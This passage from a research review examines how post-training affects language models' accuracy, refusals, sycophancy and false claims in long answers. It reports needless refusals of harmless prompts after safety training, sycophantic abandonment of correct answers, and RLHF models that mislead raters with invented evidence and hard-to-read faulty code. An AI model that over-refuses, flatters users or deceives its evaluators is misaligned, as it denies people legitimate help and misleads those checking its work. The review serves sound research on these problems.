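| After RLVR | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Between SFT and RLVR, refusals nearly quadrupled, and the answers the model still gave became slightly more accurate. If training had erased the model's knowledge of these topics, those answers should have become less accurate.

Selective refusal could hide such a loss. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half, averaging 0.65. If training lowered every score by 0.05 but also made the model refuse the harder half, its average on the questions it answered would rise to 0.75. Zahraei and colleagues tested for this in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model by keeping only the cases it answered at all four stages. Its score still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO, so selective refusal can't explain the whole improvement there.

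The base model "refused" a fifth of the questions before any post-training, probably because the label covers any reply without a number. Its score of 0.477 is also lower than it would have got by answering every question with the midpoint of the scale. The jump in accuracy at SFT may therefore come mostly from the model learning to follow the instructions.

Comparing the checkpoints shows how refusals changed at each training stage, but it can't isolate the effect of the safety examples within a stage. Refusals rose most during RLVR, where the reward normally depends on a checkable answer, so some of the added refusals may be a side effect of training for other skills.

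Safety training needn't produce these refusals. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions 2.9 points less often than benign ones, and its accuracy on the sensitive questions was 0.756, the highest of any model tested. Across all the models, those that refused more tended to be less accurate when they answered. GPT-5 shows that a model can do well on both refusals and accuracy, but we can't tell what its safety training changed without its base model for comparison.

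### Adding safety examples to ordinary training data

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of safety data is to add it to an otherwise fixed training set. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues did this with models that are now very old. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. The safety prompts came from people trying to provoke harmful replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of which were refusals.

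| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 34.8% | 79.7% |
| 500 | 77.1% | 34.8% | 79.5% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 35.2% | 79.3% |
| 2,000 | 77.1% | 34.6% | 79.3% |

These benchmarks test yes-or-no questions about a passage, elementary science and everyday physical common sense. The scores hardly changed, and the results were similar for a larger LLaMA model and Falcon 7B. The usual software for these tests compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so a model can't lower its score by refusing. The stable scores are therefore good evidence that the safety examples didn't remove this kind of knowledge.

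The same models did become worse at answering harmless questions. Bianchi and colleagues tested them on 50 safe prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model responded to more than half of these prompts with needless caution. Between 500 and 1,000 examples were enough to make harmful replies much less common, so the extra examples increased unnecessary refusals while improving safety only a little.

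None of the three benchmarks tests recall of obscure facts, where a small loss of knowledge would be easiest to miss. *Tulu 3* comes closest, comparing the model after SFT with a version trained without the safety examples. Most skills stayed roughly the same across a set of tests that included PopQA. That comparison dates from 2024 and leaves out preference training. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured plain factual recall with and without safety data, although the experiment would be inexpensive for any developer with an open training recipe.

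### The cost to reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have shown much larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They tried two kinds of example. In one, the reasoning was always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other, called SafeChain, the refusal came after a long chain of thought.

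The table gives accuracy on competition math (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 plus short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
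| s1.1 plus refusals with reasoning | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at all three tests than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered scores by an average of 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to about 31% of the harmful prompts. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% on that test is a difference of three problems.

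Huang and colleagues call the loss a "safety tax" and say the trade-off seems unavoidable, but their experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Every training example was a harmful request followed by a refusal, and they didn't train a comparison model on 1,000 harmless examples in the same style. Any data that trains a model to stop reasoning after one sentence might do similar damage. They also used only supervised fine-tuning and say the result may not hold for reinforcement learning.

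Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found much smaller losses in most cases. They also used 1,000 safety examples but added 100 harmless questions with answers from the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy on two math tests and a programming test.

| Model | Before safety training | Long reasoning in the examples | Short reasoning | No reasoning |
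|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2% | 41.9% | 42.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0% | 76.6% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5% | 73.4% | 75.3% | 54.4% |

The "long reasoning" column uses the team's improved prompt for writing safety examples. When the examples included reasoning, two models lost almost nothing and the other two lost 3 to 5 points. The two large drops came from examples without reasoning.

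The training more likely caused those drops by teaching each model to skip its reasoning on some kinds of prompt than by removing knowledge. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500, but its programming score rose slightly. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on programming but lost less than 2 points on MATH-500. A model that had lost the ability to reason should have done worse at both.

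Both teams tested the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and their results are more consistent than their conclusions. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, training on short refusals lowered the model's GPQA score from 55.6% to 40.4%, while training on SafeChain lowered it by only 1 point. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 generated SafeChain's reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training data does less damage when it resembles a model's own output. But SafeChain also improved safety only slightly, reducing harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%.

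Later papers propose ways to avoid the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while the model undergoes safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) begins with examples of reasoning about safety, then selects moderately difficult prompts and trains on them with rewards that software can check.

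### Rewarding the safe part of an answer

OpenAI's older safety training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that replaced it in GPT-5, which bases rewards on the reply instead of the request. For example, a model asked how car thieves work can give a broad overview of well-known methods without usable instructions.

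During fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that stays within the safety rules, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, $h$, and for safety, $s$, and multiplies the two:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a full but dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe partial answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore rewards the model for giving whatever part of the answer is safe. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why the model can't do more.

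Yuan and colleagues tested this on two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, and compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. In the main test, another model graded replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. People then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing which model had written them.

| Human ratings | Rated safe | Rated more helpful |
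|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies much more helpful without making them less safe overall. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two models were about equally safe, and the model with safe-completion training scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Unsafe replies rose slightly for openly malicious requests about illegal activity. With safe-completion training, unsafe replies also tended to be less serious. Of GPT-5's unsafe replies about biology, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

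Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the replies were graded. The automated scale gave a bare refusal the lowest score by definition and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. On malicious requests, where helpfulness rose by more than a point, a model could therefore improve its score just by adding safety advice to its refusals. The human ratings are better evidence that people found the replies more useful.

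The controlled pair is one of the few experiments in which only the safety training changes, but Yuan and colleagues didn't measure factual accuracy. Neither part of the reward directly checks whether a reply is true. A model that partially answers questions it once refused can make more correct claims and more false ones, and the helpfulness ratings don't distinguish between them. GPT-5's low excess refusal in Zahraei and colleagues' survey test is consistent with the new training, and its high accuracy there suggests that answering more sensitive questions didn't make its answers less accurate. But GPT-5 also differed from its predecessors in architecture and training data, so safe completions may explain only part of these results.

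## Training for human approval and a warm manner

People sometimes approve of wrong answers, so training a model for approval can make its errors more convincing without making it more accurate. In the best-known test of this, raters with limited time accepted 41% of a model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards, although a flaw in the setup gave the model little chance to learn the right answers. Training models to sound warm lowered their accuracy by about seven points on average. Human preferences are only one of several reasons models agree with users' mistakes.

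### How approval can rise without accuracy

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Raters therefore approve 65% of its answers overall. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters approve 66% of them, overall approval rises to 78% while accuracy stays at 50%.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. Both models were trained with SFT and then PPO.

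For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two replies. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

For the reading task, 35 raters had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

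| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before / after | Wrong answers accepted, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than if they had flipped a coin.

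The raters' comments help explain why. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

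### The missing story

The reading experiment had a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it.

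Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The full passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

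This undermines the claim that an ordinary RLHF setup leaves accuracy unchanged. It is weaker evidence against the finding about raters, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would find the repaired model's remaining errors easier or harder to spot. They also didn't retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

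Wen and colleagues' experiment is best read as showing what happens when the reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones. Human raters sometimes can't either, for example when they judge a medical answer without medical training, but they rarely have as little information as these reward models had.

### Training models to sound warm

Approval also depends on tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier manner makes models less reliable. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their factual content. They then used the rewritten conversations to fine-tune five finished assistants: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

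Every model made more errors afterwards. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on TriviaQA. These are large increases, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

The gap between the warm and original models changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a false belief to the question, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

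| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users' mistakes, explains only some of the warm models' additional errors, because they also did worse when the user expressed no belief. The abstract gives an increase in error rate of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

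The warm models hadn't generally lost knowledge. Their scores on MMLU and grade-school math stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, with no training, also caused errors, though fewer and less consistently. A prompt can't erase knowledge, so warmth training probably changes how the models use their knowledge.

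Ibrahim and colleagues' most useful control was to fine-tune Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct and unemotional. These "cold" models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the type of question. This rules out both fine-tuning itself and the topics of the conversations as the cause.

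It probably also rules out mistakes in the rewritten replies as an explanation. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the earlier version of the paper, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual error GPT-4o introduced in the first rewrite would normally have remained in the second.

The control doesn't isolate warmth completely. The instructions for the warm replies also asked for reassurance, casual language and validation of the user's feelings, so the training may have taught the models to validate people directly rather than through a warm tone. For GPT-4o, the cold training also used a lower learning rate.

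More importantly for RLHF, the experiment used supervised fine-tuning on a style, without raters choosing between replies or a reward model scoring them. It shows that a trait many people like can reduce accuracy, but not that preference training produces that trait or causes the same loss of accuracy.

### Does preference data favor agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is a major source of the idea that human preferences cause sycophancy. The researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its correct answers.

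They also analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. GPT-4 labeled each pair of replies on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favored truthful replies.

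Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is often appropriate because users are often right. They compared how agreeable the chosen and rejected replies were in Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which contains comparisons by people in five countries. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the chosen reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

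| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement was much stronger when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena's users showed the opposite pattern. How much people prefer agreement therefore depends on who is choosing and what they are asked to judge.

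Even a slight preference can matter once training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let $p$ be the share of a model's replies that agree with a user's false claim. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, the odds of agreement change like this:

$$\frac{p_{new}}{1-p_{new}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the replies that agree with the user, and $m_0$ is the same average over the replies that correct the user. Agreement increases whenever $m_1 > m_0$, and the increase is largest when the model was already unsure. For example, if every agreeing reply scores 0.1 higher than every correcting one and $\beta = 0.1$, a model that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%.

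For each of many prompts containing a false belief, the researchers used public reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

### Sycophancy before preference training

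If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should rarely be sycophantic before it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models with public checkpoints. The table gives two of their measures: how often a model abandoned a correct math or medical answer when a user argued against it, and how often it sided with the user's opinion on a debatable question.

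| Measure and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons correct answer: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answer: Tulu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares user's opinion: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Shares user's opinion: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
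| Shares user's opinion: Tulu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

On factual questions, preference training reduced sycophancy in two of the three models. On opinions, most of it was there after SFT.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that base models mostly kept their multiple-choice answers when a user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while post-trained models often gave them up. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested often gave way, perhaps because the rebuttals in that study escalated to detailed arguments and citations. Both studies found that Tulu 3 was already sycophantic after SFT and became less so after DPO.

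Yao and colleagues also show how overconfidence can hide sycophancy. A suggestion changes a model's answer only if it shifts the logits by more than the original answer's lead. If "I think the answer is B" adds 2 to B's logit relative to A's, it overturns a lead of 1 for A but not a lead of 5. Post-training widened these leads, so models changed fewer answers when the suggestion came with the question, even though it often moved their probabilities as much as before or more. When the same suggestion came after the model had answered, post-trained models switched from a correct answer 61% to 100% of the time.

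DPO can still make sycophancy much worse. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. Most of the increase came from "delta learning" pairs, which treat a stronger model's reply as better than a weaker model's. Nobody judges the individual replies, so OLMo 3 seems to have learned sycophancy from the stronger model rather than from people's preference for agreement. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller change in OLMo 3 with different tests, so the size of DPO's effect is still uncertain.

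### Better raters, better checks and cleaner data

If rater error causes the effect, rewarding correct answers directly should remove it, and the evidence for this is fairly good. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues' 23-point gain came largely from letting the models see the passage.

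In a similar test, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each of a set of popular misconceptions, and used a reward model to select the best reply. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies selected by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward model that always ranked truthful replies first. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversations scored by Claude 2's reward model also reduced sycophancy, but by much less.

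These results mostly depend on knowing the right answer, which ordinary raters don't. Wen and colleagues' raters had a financial reason to be accurate, and the programmers could run the code, yet both groups accepted more errors after RLHF. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually preferred a truthful correction to a persuasive falsehood, but did so less reliably on harder misconceptions. Collecting more votes won't help if the raters all make the same mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can also bias many raters in the same direction, and that checks for disagreement can miss this bias.

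Changing who rates the replies may help. Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may share the misconception, but they haven't tested this. Community Alignment's near-zero preference for agreement is encouraging, although its prompts and replies also differ from those in the other two datasets.

Another option is to leave the ratings alone and subtract a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.1 would keep agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty prevents an increase in agreement while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and it doesn't reduce the sycophancy a model had before preference training.

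Yang and colleagues found an internal direction associated with sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly the training datasets activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which happens before preference training. This suggests that developers would have to clean the SFT data to reduce sycophancy, but the finding is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't retrain the models without those datasets.

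Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They haven't tested either method, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy lost to warmth either one would recover.

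## Long answers and preference data built for factual accuracy

Ordinary post-training makes a model's long answers longer, and many of the added claims are false. The average biography by one 70-billion-parameter model contained 14 false claims before SFT and DPO and 35 after. But when DPO used pairs in which the preferred answer was the more accurate one, false claims in biographies fell by more than 60% and correct ones increased.

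### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A biography usually contains both correct and incorrect claims, so researchers use a language model to split it into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and check each one against a source. FActScore, a widely used tool, checks claims against Wikipedia and reports the share that are supported. Two later tools, SAFE and VeriScore, use Google Search instead.

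For *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people check 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority verdict on 70% of them and SAFE on 84%. The team's own tool, which checks Wikipedia first and then Google, agreed on 89%. FActScore relies on a single Wikipedia page, so a biography loses credit for correctly naming a film's director if the name appears only on the film's page. FActScore's error rates are therefore probably too high, and comparisons between models are more reliable than any single score.

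A longer answer can also contain more errors than a shorter one even when a higher share of its claims is correct. For example, an answer with 30 claims, 80% of them correct, contains 6 false claims, while an answer with 10 claims, 70% of them correct, contains 3.

Length also affects the score. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 100-word biographies, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5% at around 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the longer biographies contain nearly nine times as many false claims as the shorter ones.

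They also tested why this happens. Neither an error placed in the first sentence nor a long stretch of earlier text had much effect on the accuracy of what followed. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. This suggests that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably and turns to less certain ones.

Preference training usually lengthens answers, so a fair comparison needs answers of similar length, or at least separate counts of correct and false claims.

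### Learning from answers the model couldn't have written

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trace the extra false claims to fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know and to rewards that favor detail. In a small initial experiment, they had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model write biographies with and without retrieved reference text, then trained copies of the model on the biographies.

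| Llama 2 7B | Share correct | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved text | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with retrieval | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

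Training on the more accurate biographies made the model less accurate. With SFT the difference was only about two false claims per biography, but with DPO it was far larger. In the last row, every preferred biography came from the model with retrieval and every rejected one from the model without it. DPO could therefore teach the model to write as if it had a reference text, without giving it the facts.

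Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, isolated the effect of unfamiliar facts. They used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and short questions built from the Wikidata database. They collected 170 answers from the model to each question, using ten different sets of solved examples, and called a fact unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

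The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at its best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorized them and become worse at other questions. A simple formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the dataset made up of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. On a dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, learning only the known ones gives an accuracy of 40.6%, while learning all of them gives 36.4%.

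The damage extended to facts the model had already known. On test questions that the base model had always answered correctly, a copy trained only on unknown facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. A copy trained on facts the base model sometimes got right still scored 97.5% after 50 passes. Later work reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, which may explain the damage.

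This is good evidence that learning unfamiliar facts can cause errors elsewhere, but we can't infer from it how much of the problem in ordinary assistants has this cause. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers, and the harm appeared mainly after far more training than the one or two passes in the newer experiments below.

They also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". With equal numbers of known and unknown facts, wrong answers fell from 57% of the test questions to 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. The model made fewer errors mainly because it answered only 59% of the questions.

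### How FLAME changes both stages

Lin and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for their main experiment. Their ordinary training began with SFT on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They then applied DPO, with the fine-tuned model itself judging which of its answers best followed the instructions.

FLAME first asks the model which instructions need a factual answer, and changes the training only for those:

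- During SFT, answers sampled from the base model replace the human-written ones, so the model sees fewer facts it doesn't know.
- During DPO, the usual preference pairs stay, and extra pairs reward accuracy. A checker with access to retrieved text scores several answers to the same instruction, and the most accurate becomes the preferred answer and the least accurate the rejected one. The team drops a pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

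The table gives results on 183 biographies. The win rate is how often, on 805 general instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to those of the ordinary SFT and DPO model.

| Llama 2 70B | Share correct | Correct claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
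| Ordinary SFT, DPO on accuracy pairs only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME SFT | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
| FLAME SFT and DPO | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |
| Meta's Llama 2 Chat | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 | 66.2% |

Ordinary SFT added about 6 correct claims and 13 false ones to each biography, and ordinary DPO added another 3.5 correct and 8 false. At both stages, about 30% of the net increase in claims was correct. DPO also made answers to general instructions 64% longer, which is consistent with more detailed answers earning higher reward.

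On a separate set of fact-seeking instructions, however, ordinary DPO raised the share of correct claims from 38.6% to 41.6%. The number of false claims per answer still rose, from 29.0 to 34.6.

Compared with ordinary SFT and DPO, the full FLAME method produced 19% fewer false claims and 5% more correct ones, with about the same win rate. On average, then, its advantage didn't come from giving less information, although it did give less about at least one little-known person in the published examples, for whom the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography with many errors. FLAME's biographies still contained twice as many false claims as the base model's.

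Llama 2 Chat had the highest win rate and the most false claims. Its training data is private, so this comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

### Preference pairs that reward truth

The accuracy pairs in FLAME build on earlier work. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, showed that software can create such pairs without human labels:

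1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and GPT-3.5 splits them into claims.
2. Software scores each claim in one of two ways. One is to check it against Wikipedia with FActScore. The other is to turn the claim into a question and use a base model's sampled agreement over 20 replies.
3. Each answer's score is the average over its claims. In every pair of answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer for DPO.

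The consistency score depends on the base model being calibrated, as base models usually are on this measure. The score isn't affected by whether the claim matches the base model's most common reply. If an answer gives Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace as Lyon and the base model replies "Paris" 20 times out of 20, the false claim gets a perfect score. The method mostly rewards the model for writing about topics it has learned well.

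Tian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on biographies and on questions about medical conditions, then tested them on new people and conditions. The table shows the average number of correct and false claims per answer, with the share that were correct in brackets.

| Llama 2 7B | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 / 5.2 (70%) | 11.8 / 6.8 (64%) |
| Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | 19.0 / 6.4 (75%) | 9.6 / 5.5 (64%) |
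| DPO, pairs from Wikipedia checks | 17.1 / 2.0 (90%) | 12.5 / 3.5 (78%) |
| DPO, pairs from consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 (85%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (70%) |

Models trained with DPO on pairs from Wikipedia checks had a share of false claims 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. This comparison favors the new models because they had trained on exactly these two tasks, while Chat is a general assistant. SFT is a fairer baseline, and DPO produced a clearly lower share of false claims than SFT and more correct claims on both tasks. Training on the consistency pairs also reduced false claims, but it produced slightly fewer correct ones.

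Human checkers also found an improvement, so it wasn't just an artifact of FActScore. In answers from the older Llama 1 models, the share of claims they judged correct rose from 58% after SFT to 85% after DPO on biographies, and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The method did less for Llama 2 Chat, a finished assistant. Training it on the Wikipedia pairs cut false claims in biographies from 6.4 to 4.1 but hardly changed them on medical questions.

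So whether DPO adds false claims depends on which answers the preference pairs reward. But neither Tian and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report calibration. DPO tends to sharpen probabilities, so a model trained this way might make fewer errors and still be overconfident about those it still makes.

DPO on pairs of whole answers can also make false sentences more likely, since even the preferred answer may contain some. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the true sentences in the preferred answer and the false ones in the rejected answer.

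### Accurate answers that miss the question

Rewarding accuracy alone invites shortcuts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an early model that, when asked who Leon Wildes is, replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant with a reward in three parts:

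$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number. The first part rewards accuracy, and the second rewards detail. The third adds a bonus when a language model judges the answer better than the one the assistant gave before this training. The team used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rates show how often GPT-4o preferred the trained assistant's answers to the original assistant's.

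| Reward | Share correct | Correct claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
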